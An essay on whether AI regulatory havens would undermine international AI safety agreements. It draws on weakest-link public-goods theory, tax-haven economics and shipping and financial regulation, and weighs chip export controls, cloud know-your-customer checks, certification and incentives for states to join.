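One haven outside an AI agreement could undo almost none of the agreement's benefit or almost all of it, depending on which training runs moved there and whether damage from an accident crossed borders. Much AI risk probably works more like pollution, where every reduction helps. People who say that a single haven would defeat any agreement assume that AI safety works like eradicating a disease, where one failure can undo the whole effort. Economists also disagree about how much harm tax havens do, and some think havens can even benefit high-tax countries.

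### Sums and weakest links

A public good is something people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it, such as clean air. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that sometimes only the smallest contribution counts, as with the links of a chain, and sometimes only the largest.

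Suppose four countries each make an effort of 10 and a fifth makes an effort of 2. If efforts add up, the total is 42 out of a possible 50, so the fifth country does limited damage. If only the weakest link counts, the result is 2, however hard the other four try. If only the best effort counts, as in the search for a vaccine, the result is 10 and the fifth country makes no difference.

The economist Scott Barrett describes disease eradication as a weakest-link problem in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). While smallpox circulated anywhere, other countries had to keep vaccinating. The eradication campaign took about $100 million in foreign aid and brought benefits of about $1.35 billion a year, but a single country could have foiled it. Climate change, by contrast, depends on total emissions. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*,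 notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter much for the climate, whereas eradicating polio requires every country to cooperate.

Hirshleifer found that people are less likely to leave the work to others when the weakest link determines the outcome, because nobody else can make up for their shortfall. The last country with smallpox had its own reasons to get rid of it. An AI haven would have less reason to tighten its rules, because lax rules would earn it money and it might expect most of the harm to fall elsewhere.

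### Taxes, ships and AI

Tax revenue is additive. If companies owe a government $100 billion and avoid $5 billion through a haven, the government still collects $95 billion. But closing havens one at a time may recover very little if their customers move to those still open. This displacement can make an additive problem behave like a weakest-link one. Barrett describes a milder version, trade leakage, in which countries that cut pollution raise their industries' costs and some polluting production moves abroad.

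The harm from unsafe ships also mostly adds up flag by flag, because a rusty tanker under one flag doesn't make a tanker under another flag less safe. In European ports, black-listed flags account for only a small share of inspections, so the worst registries have not set the standard for everyone else. A table from Barrett's book, reproduced by AI Impacts (2016), lists "vessel reflagging" as a weakest-link problem, which would be right if every owner could switch to the worst registry without any drawback. The worst registries still do damage abroad. Lloyd's List blames registries that ask no questions for helping the shadow fleet to grow.

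AI risk is harder to classify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that misuse or malfunctions in one place can cause harm anywhere in the world. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument for involving more countries may be that an effective regime has to be global, and compares AI with both climate change and pandemic preparedness. These comparisons have different implications for how much one uncovered jurisdiction matters. A treaty covering 95% of the world's emissions could achieve most of what a universal one would, but a disease eliminated from 95% of countries has not been eradicated.

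Some parts of AI safety depend on the single best effort. AI Impacts counts the technical problem of making a very powerful AI safe as one of these, because one country could solve it for everybody. A haven couldn't stop other countries from finding a solution, but developers there could decline to use it.

### Would one haven defeat an agreement?

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose developers carry out 100 risky training runs a year, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leading to a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is

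1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

| What happens | Runs that remain risky | Chance of disaster per run | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country has rules | 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Rules make 95 runs safe | 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 50 runs move to a haven and rules make the rest safe | 50 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 50 runs move to a haven and become twice as risky | 50 | 0.2% | 9.5% |

With 50 runs in the haven, the agreement still cuts the risk roughly in half, but the risk is almost ten times what it would have been if only five runs had escaped the rules. If developers also take fewer precautions in the haven, the benefit can disappear, as in the last row. If the risk per run more than doubles there, the world is in more danger than if nobody had passed any rules.

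The harm depends heavily on how much activity moves to the uncovered jurisdiction. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that severe restrictions on access to AI models are likely to push demand towards providers outside Western regulation, and finds some support for this in events since the United States restricted chip exports in 2022. That argument mainly concerns model users, who can switch providers far more easily than a developer can move a frontier training run.

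The harm also depends on which runs move. Suppose that five frontier runs each have a 1.8% chance of causing a disaster and the other 95 have a 0.01% chance each. The total risk without rules is again about 9.5%. If 50 of the smaller runs go to a haven and the rules make all the others safe, the remaining risk is about 0.5%. If only the five frontier runs go, it is about 8.7%. A haven with a single very large data centre could therefore do far more harm than one with a few hundred chips and many small customers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that governance may need to apply to all countries, but particularly to those whose companies are at the frontier.

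Other countries are at risk only if the harm also spreads beyond the haven. If only a tenth of the disasters in the 50-run example would do serious damage abroad, the yearly risk to other countries is about 0.5%, not 4.9%. A faulty system that runs only the haven's own power stations might fail without hurting anyone abroad. A model that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen is much harder to contain, and Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem because a release anywhere threatens everyone. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* predicts that AI will put bioweapons within reach of many more people if governments remove safeguards. Other countries could block access to a model that a company in the haven sells online, but they could do little once someone had published its weights.

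The weakest-link view is right if a single run is dangerous enough. If one run had a 50% chance of causing a global catastrophe, five runs would have a 97% chance of causing at least one, so an agreement that stopped 95 runs out of 100 would achieve almost nothing. Much of the disagreement about havens therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous the most advanced AI would be. Someone who fears that the first superintelligence could end human control has good reason to want every country covered, while someone mainly worried about many smaller accidents can accept some gaps.

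An agreement can cover every country without giving every country a say. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* aims to stop anybody anywhere from advancing towards superintelligence, but it would leave decisions to a small council, which could later add states with particular leverage over AI development. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small group might take on the work. A few powerful states can be a "privileged group", meaning that they gain enough from a public good to provide it even if others contribute nothing. The paper also warns that great powers acting separately may set off a race that cancels some of the benefit.

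### Do tax havens do harm at all?

Slemrod and Wilson call tax havens parasitic because havens live off other countries' revenue. In the published version of their model (2009), eliminating some or all havens makes non-haven countries better off. Closing a small number of the larger havens also benefits the remaining havens, because they can charge more for their services.

Wilson (2014), in *Tax Havens in a World of Competing Countries*, explains how tax havens do damage. Suppose investors need a 5% return after tax, and a company pays 2% of its capital in tax and another 0.5% to lawyers and accountants to avoid paying more, so an investment has to earn 7.5%. If the government raises its tax rate enough to collect another 1%, the company has more to gain from avoidance and might spend an extra 0.3% on it. The investment then has to earn 8.8%, and more projects go abroad than if the tax had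 risen without the extra avoidance. Governments respond by keeping taxes lower and providing fewer public services than their residents would like, and they also have to spend money on enforcement.

Hong and Smart (2006), in *In praise of tax havens*, a working paper they published in a journal in 2010, reach the opposite conclusion. They consider a country that has to tax all companies at the same rate because its tax office can't tell which ones could easily leave. Local business owners can't move, but multinationals can. A multinational can also lower its tax by lending money to its local subsidiary through a haven and deducting the interest. The return its investment must earn before tax is

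*r*(1 − *bt*) / (1 − *t*),

where *r* is the return investors need, *t* is the tax rate, and *b* is the share of the investment that comes as a loan from the haven.

If investors need 6% after tax and the tax rate is 40%, an investment without a haven loan must earn 10% before tax. If half the money is lent through a haven, the investment needs to earn only 8%, so the country attracts more foreign investment. The government could then raise the tax rate to about 57% before the required return was back at 10%. Local owners would pay the higher rate in full, and the government could give the extra revenue to workers while keeping foreign investment at least as high as it was without the haven. Workers would gain at local owners' expense, which Hong and Smart count as an improvement because they assume the government cares more about workers' incomes.

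| Assumption or result | Slemrod and Wilson | Hong and Smart |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes available | Separate taxes on capital and wages, at any rate | One corporate tax rate for local and multinational companies |
| Why governments tax companies | To fund public services when people can evade taxes on wages | To move income from local business owners to workers |
| Competition | Many countries compete for investment | One small country chooses its own tax rate |
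| Effect of havens on tax rates | Rates fall | Rates rise, if they start at 50% or less |
| Best policy | Eliminate havens | Limit the use of havens without ending it |

Even in Hong and Smart's model, companies use havens more than is good for the country once the costs of tax planning are included. The case for havens also depends heavily on the tax office not knowing which companies are mobile. Wilson asks why a government that wants to tax mobile companies lightly doesn't do so directly. Many governments already offer foreign companies special terms, so they can evidently identify some of the mobile ones. Special terms can also intensify tax competition. In one version of a model by Mongrain and Wilson, two identical countries that offer foreign companies special rates collect only five-ninths as much tax as they would with a single rate, although the result can reverse if many companies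 can move cheaply.

Wilson also describes a more indirect benefit, from a model by Johannesen. A country that has attracted profits with a fairly low tax rate may lose them to havens that charge no tax. If it then stops competing for profits and raises its rate, high-tax countries lose less business to it, and that gain can outweigh what they lose to the havens.

The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Hong and Smart cite studies that found no decline in effective tax rates on new investment in rich countries, which is consistent with their model. But the model also predicts that official tax rates should rise, and these had fallen while governments made deductions less generous. Laffitte's finding that new havens widened the gap between taxes on workers and taxes on capital fits Slemrod and Wilson somewhat better.

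Hong and Smart's argument doesn't carry over well to AI safety. A finance ministry may reasonably let a multinational avoid some tax if doing so keeps a factory open. A safety regulator has much less to gain from letting mobile developers avoid its rules, because those developers may be training the most dangerous models.

### The case for lighter AI jurisdictions

Human Progress defends AI havens as useful competition between governments. It argues that a McDonald's serves its customers well because of the Burger King across the street, not because of inspectors. Regulation can protect established companies from new rivals, and Human Progress suspects that OpenAI's early warnings about AI were partly meant to gain that protection. A similar defence of tax havens from the Cato Institute praises tax competition for restraining politicians' greed.

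An uncovered jurisdiction can do some good. Regulators make mistakes, and a single worldwide standard would spread each mistake everywhere. Suppose every country requires a licence that delays medical AI systems by a year without making them any safer. The harm from the delay would be hard to see. If one country allows the systems immediately and its patients do better, voters elsewhere have evidence against the rule.

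But competition corrects mistakes only if people can see the results. A restaurant that makes its customers ill soon loses them, whereas a haven can run a serious risk for years without anything going wrong. In the example with 50 risky runs a year, the haven would have about a 61% chance of going ten years without a disaster. Other governments might take its clean record as proof that their own rules were unnecessary, and relax them.

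The haven would also bear little of the cost if it were wrong. Suppose a disaster would cost the world $10 trillion. With a 4.9% chance each year, the expected cost is about $490 billion a year. If the haven has 0.1% of the world's economy and suffers in proportion, its share is about $490 million a year. Hosting would look like a good deal to its government if it earned the haven $2 billion a year, even though people elsewhere would face almost all of the expected loss and have no say in the decision.

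An accident could hurt innovation as well. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that a few high-profile incidents anywhere can cause enough unease to keep everyone from enjoying a technology's benefits. A disaster in a lightly regulated country could therefore lead to much harsher rules in countries whose developers had been careful.

The defence works best for rules on things like company formation, taxes and business licences, where a country that chooses badly mostly hurts itself. Most of what Human Progress praises falls into this group. A country could offer all of it and still apply the same safety rules to frontier training as other countries do.

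## Which of these pressures could work on an AI haven?

The strongest pressure other countries could put on an AI haven is a threat to stop selling it chips. Large markets could also refuse AI models from places with lax rules. Public lists of havens would probably achieve little on their own, because no industry has the same reasons to act on them as banks have to act on FATF's lists. All of these methods depend on the United States, which designs most of the chips and has most of the computing power.

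### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) adapts the FATF model to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The organization would check whether a country had adopted agreed safety rules and could enforce them.

In their example, a certified country would license large training runs, the companies conducting them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre couldn't rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. They suggest licensing any model that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations to train. By Belfield's figures, that is a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, so the threshold would now have to be much higher to cover only the most advanced models.

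National regulators would inspect the companies, because countries with leading developers would fear that international inspectors might pass on their secrets. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for it, but would still have to punish violations itself.

Lewis Ho and colleagues compare four kinds of organisation in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. One would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, much like the body that Trager and colleagues propose. A scientific commission would seek agreement on the risks of AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would build advanced AI, or buy access to it, and share it with countries that lack it. A joint research project would work on making AI safe. Of the four, only the standards body could put pressure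 on a haven, though the collaborative could offer one access to advanced AI. Ho and colleagues worry that international standards would lag behind AI progress, and suggest that smaller groups of countries may have to deal with urgent risks first.

Countries have also not agreed on what to certify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that they differ over how developers must report, who must evaluate a model, and whether bad results have consequences. Some only impose bans, while others allow things under conditions, so a treaty written for one approach would suit the other poorly.

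A rough form of public grading already exists. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries from S, the best, down to D. On AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, a country can get a B just for having a policy, but the two higher grades also require regulatory action. The index relies on public searches to assess cross-border enforcement, whereas FATF sends assessors to the country. An AI index based on published documents would therefore have the same weakness as FATF's early evaluations, which dealt mainly with laws.

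The main problem is that a country advertising its lack of AI rules would hardly mind failing an inspection, and better inspections would not change that. Certification can change the country's behaviour only if other countries make something valuable depend on it.

### Refusing models at the border

Airlines already face a system like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well each country oversees aviation and publishes the results. If the American regulator finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. A careful airline can therefore lose business because of its government's failings, so it has a reason to lobby for better oversight.

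Trager and colleagues propose that governments ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. A country might have to adopt this ban to get its own certificate. Governments normally need political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, but under this rule punishment would be the default, and they would need political will to withhold it. Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that international treaties tied to trade were much more likely to achieve their aims.

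A ban on models trained in havens would be hard to enforce because nobody can tell where a model was trained by inspecting it. Timber poses a similar problem, since a plank from a well-managed forest looks like any other. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood, therefore has auditors check each business that handles it. An AI regulator could ask for computing bills and chip records. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips for months, so a developer that trained a model in a haven and claimed to have done it in Texas would need convincing false records. The origin of a small model would be much easier to disguise. Customs officers could almost never find out whether an engineer had used a forbidden model to design a car, so banning the models is more practical than banning everything made with them.

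Losing market access also matters only to developers who want to sell in the markets concerned. The threat would not stop a company from using a model internally, publishing its weights for free, or selling it only in countries without such rules. Russia's shadow fleet avoids European port inspections in much the same way. But a model can do harm without ever officially entering the market, whereas a substandard ship still has to come into port somewhere. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises the aviation and shipping bodies but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions.

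### Rules that follow companies abroad

The American government has more scope than any other to regulate its companies' data centres abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* found American but no Chinese operators in 26 countries, Chinese but no American ones in eight, and both in five.

The most detailed proposal of this kind would make cloud companies check their customers, as banks do. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim set it out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Before a customer could use enough computing to train a frontier model, the cloud company would have to find out who owned and ran the customer's business and what the computing was for. It would report high-risk customers to the government and cut them off if told to.

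The cloud company could use its billing records to tell which customers were approaching the threshold. If the threshold is 10²⁶ calculations and an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice, a customer would reach it after about 70 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, or 35 million and 56 million chip-hours. They point out that a cloud company can close an account at any time, whereas a government can't take back a chip after exporting it.

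*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and others, adds that cloud companies could help protect models from theft and check some of what developers tell regulators. The companies can probably distinguish a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model from signs such as power consumption and traffic between chips. They can't yet verify which data a developer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data.

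Customers could try to evade the checks by splitting a large job among several cloud companies, much as bank customers split up their cash transactions after American banks had to report those above $10,000. Splitting a frontier training run is harder because the chips have to exchange so much data, and Egan and Heim want cloud companies to share information to detect split jobs. Developers with their own data centres are a bigger gap, because no outside company is there to check them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as the main limit of the FATF model, which works through banks. The American government could still regulate an American developer directly, but it would have much less power over a Gulf company using its own data centre.

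Egan and Heim warn that if the United States acted alone, customers who valued privacy might move to foreign cloud companies. They therefore want an international body like FATF to align the rules. The United States has not gone far in this direction. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers and reports on their large training runs. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. His administration's new limits on remote access to chips do not require developers to train safely.

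### Cutting off chips

FATCA worked because foreign banks could not do without American investments. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, and Belfield proposes using them as leverage through a "Secure Chips Agreement". An international agency would set safety standards and monitor compliance. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country that improved its rules could start buying again.

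Belfield models the agreement on nuclear controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that don't accept IAEA safeguards. Chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment. He reports that each type of equipment on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The companies needed to make the chips are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a haven couldn't block the agreement by refusing to sign.

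Taiwan would need special arrangements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that any AI agreement has to deal with Taiwan's position because of the chipmaker TSMC. Few countries recognise Taiwan as a state, so it might have to apply the rules through its own export law without signing the agreement.

Cutting off a haven's chip supply would weaken it gradually. Its existing chips would keep working but would soon be out of date. If the world's largest AI site kept doubling in size every ten months, a haven's site that started out equally large and got no more chips would be an eighth of the leader's size after two and a half years. That would deter a developer planning to stay, but not one that needed the site for a single three-month run.

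Belfield also discusses chips that would need regular permission to keep running at full speed, which would let governments act much faster. Sellers could check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply, which would take slightly longer if the chip had been moved from Europe to China. Governments would have to require these features before the haven bought its chips.

Smuggling would weaken the ban, as it has weakened American controls on China. But smuggling would be much harder for a small host trying to hide 100,000 chips in one enormous building than for China, a huge country with its own technology industry. The ban would also give China a reason to sell its own chips to the haven, although China has few to spare.

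### Removing the haven's advantage

The minimum tax took away the benefit of moving to a haven by letting other countries collect what the haven didn't. A safety rule could work similarly. Suppose a country requires a review that takes three months and costs $20 million, and a developer avoids it by training a model in a haven. When the developer tries to sell the model in that country, the regulator requires the same review and charges the same fee, so the developer saves nothing there by using the haven. If the haven carries out an equivalent review first, the regulator accepts the result, so the haven can keep the fees and the jobs.

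One jurisdiction with a large market could do this alone. Unlike the tax backstop, this would work even if the developer had no staff or buildings there, because the jurisdiction could act when the developer tried to sell there, as the European Union can under its AI law.

A government that collects €15 million a year late has lost very little, but a review after training can't undo an accident during the run or recover a stolen model. This method therefore suits tests that regulators want before a model's release. It would not work for a rule requiring permission before training, unless the regulator permanently refused any model trained without permission.

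### Would companies act without orders?

Banks lose little revenue by dropping customers in grey-listed countries, but a cloud company would lose far more by dropping a developer that was paying it about $6 billion for three months' use of a gigawatt of chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that some cloud companies have close financial ties to AI developers, as Microsoft has to OpenAI, which gives them an unusually strong incentive to help those developers hide violations. Its proposed remedies include extra outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers.

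Chip makers have no better reason to act by themselves. Nvidia earns as much from a chip sold to a lax country as from one sold to a strict country. TSMC makes chips for other companies and may not know where they end up. But chip makers are useful because there are so few of them. Belfield thinks a basic register of advanced chips could start with reports from only six companies.

Insurers enforce standards in shipping partly because tankers need cover to enter most ports. AI developers generally don't need insurance against a catastrophe to train or sell a model. A policy on a data centre covers risks like fire, and the insurer has little reason to care what the model inside can do. If governments made developers liable for disasters and required them to carry insurance, insurers would start asking what the models can do. But they might refuse to cover frontier training, because they have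 no past losses to calculate a premium from and the largest claims could bankrupt them.

Investors are the most promising substitute for banks. Someone who has lent billions of dollars to build a data centre in a haven could lose much of it if the site can't get new chips or its customers can't sell their models. Lenders might therefore pull out, or charge more, as soon as governments credibly threatened to impose such restrictions. But this pressure would depend on lenders expecting governments to act, and a state-owned fund with political reasons to build there might ignore the risk.

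*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which supports independent certification of AI systems, similarly argues that certificates have mattered in other industries because markets and governments gave them force.

Banks, too, were unwilling enforcers at first. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. By 2022, banks worldwide were spending an estimated $274 billion a year on such checks. Checks on AI computing would cost far less because few customers can afford a frontier training run, but governments would probably have to punish somebody before cloud companies took the checks seriously.

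### How long each method took

Most of the older campaigns took so long that AI would have changed completely in the meantime. The table measures each campaign from the first serious proposal or the founding of the responsible organisation to the earliest effect with good evidence.

| Method | Start | Rules in use | Earliest clear effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port inspections in Europe | 1978 | 1982 | Fewer faults on ships inspected from 1996 | 18 years at most |
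| FATF lists | 1989 | 2000 | First countries leave the list after changing their laws, 2001 | 12 years |
| Tax information on request | 1998 | 2009 | Deposits in havens fall by about 11%, by 2011 | 13 years |
| Automatic exchange of bank data, starting with FATCA | 2010 | 2014 to 2018 | Deposits in havens fall by about 12%, by 2017 | 7 years |
| Global minimum tax | 2019 | 2024 | Large groups' tax rates rise by 1 to 2 points, 2024 | 5 years |

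These dates aren't strictly comparable. Ships may have improved before anyone measured it, and a new money laundering law is a weaker result than a fall in hidden deposits. FATF's pressure can also work within about a year once the organisation exists, as it did in Thailand.

Even five years is a long time in AI. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $3 million in five years. A haven that now lacks the power or chips for such a run could by then do it in a small data centre. Frontier runs would also have grown, so a chip ban might still keep the haven from training the newest models. But it might no longer prevent the haven from training models that governments had considered dangerous when the campaign began.

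Nuclear oversight developed no faster. The IAEA dates from 1957, but countries did not agree on its model for inspections until the early 1970s. Belfield accepts that the institutions he proposes might take years or decades to build, and suggests starting with joint testing and a chip register. In 2023, Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could agree on the structure of their proposed organisation within six months of a global summit. The first AI summit, held in Britain that November, produced a declaration but no such organisation.

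The faster campaigns used power that governments already had. FATCA relied on the importance of American investments, and the minimum tax relied on existing tax offices. Chip controls have a similar advantage. The United States announced its controls on China and put them into effect in the same month. It could add a safety condition to its export licences without a treaty, although deciding which countries met the condition would take longer.

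### When the lax jurisdiction is a great power

The United States has stayed out of automatic exchange and won an exemption from much of the minimum tax. It could do the same with AI rules. Trager and colleagues concede that if a few key markets left their scheme, others might stop enforcing it and it could collapse.

Supporters can reply that unequal systems still restrain the countries they cover. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, yet by Belfield's count 178 of the 193 members of the United Nations belong to the IAEA. Automatic exchange also reduced tax evasion without full American participation. A great power that doesn't regulate its own developers may still want to stop other countries from becoming havens. Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad suggests this, and Belfield notes that both American parties have supported chip controls.

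This reply is good if the haven is somewhere like Argentina, but much weaker if it is the United States, because most of the world's AI computing would then be outside the agreement. Other countries would also lose their best means of pressure, which is withholding chips and the machines for making them. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory still do this, but both depend on the United States for their security. The European Union could still review American models before they are sold in Europe, but it would risk the sort of retaliation that won the United States its tax exemption, and it could do little about dangerous training inside the United States.

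Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of mutual hostility and fears of spying. The agreement he proposes would still be less harsh on China than an unconditional ban, since a country could regain access to chips by accepting monitoring. But China might not trust an agency run by its rivals.

### Who writes the rules

Small states defeated the OECD's first tax campaign partly by pointing out that its members broke their own rules. An AI haven could make the same complaint about a club of rich countries that kept the best chips for themselves. Belfield expects this complaint, which critics have long made about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and thinks the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their access to chips.

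Trager and colleagues suggest giving seats on the organisation's board to countries without leading AI companies, along with independent experts. Countries with advanced AI industries would also need strong influence, or they might not join. The IAEA handles this by reserving board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. A small club could agree on rules faster, but Ho and colleagues warn that it may have trouble persuading others to join.

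Practical help can make an inspection seem less like an accusation. After ICAO found serious problems in Kyrgyzstan's aviation oversight in 2016, its staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there. An AI organisation could also inspect its founding members first and publish the results. The OECD would have avoided its most damaging criticism if it had done this.

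Fairer procedures matter most when a campaign relies on persuasion. For years, critics have complained about FATF's treatment of poor countries, yet those countries still change their laws because they fear losing business. A chip ban would probably work on a small host even if its government considered the ban unjust. But resentment would make smuggling and Chinese chips more attractive, and the countries applying the ban would need to keep it up for many years.

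### Paying countries to join

Governments could instead make joining more profitable than becoming a haven. Ho and colleagues suggest that their Frontier AI Collaborative could give countries access to its technology if they accept safety rules. Belfield's agency would have to spread the benefits of AI as well as police it, as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy. He also reports that a French government commission proposed a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a scheme to finance computing in developing countries.

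Many countries would value the offer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a finding by Lehdonvirta and colleagues that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the groups of data centres from which cloud companies rent out computing. China and the United States together had 49 of the regions with AI chips, and the rest of the world had 52.

Paying countries not to become havens could cost far less than the harm it prevented. In the earlier illustration, a haven earned $2 billion a year while causing expected losses of $490 billion worldwide. Paying 30 possible hosts $2 billion each would cost $60 billion a year. But a country that had never planned to become a haven could threaten to do so to get paid. In Elsayyad and Konrad's model, the last country to hold out could demand the most, so a coalition would do better to make all its offers at once.

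Remote access to computing has an advantage over cash or chips as payment, because the coalition can cut it off as soon as a country breaks the rules. But access could spread dangerous abilities. Ho and colleagues warn that the most capable systems can be used for both good and harm, and that thieves or imitators might copy them. They also doubt that access would do much for a poor country that lacks the skills, infrastructure and local businesses to use it.

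The Emirates have already accepted a bargain of this kind, agreeing to extra restrictions in return for American chips. The United States asked for protections against China, not for rules on safe training, but the deal suggests that a rich host with plenty of energy will give up some independence for a steady supply of chips. Argentina, which hopes to attract the same chips and American companies, might accept similar conditions if the United States set them.
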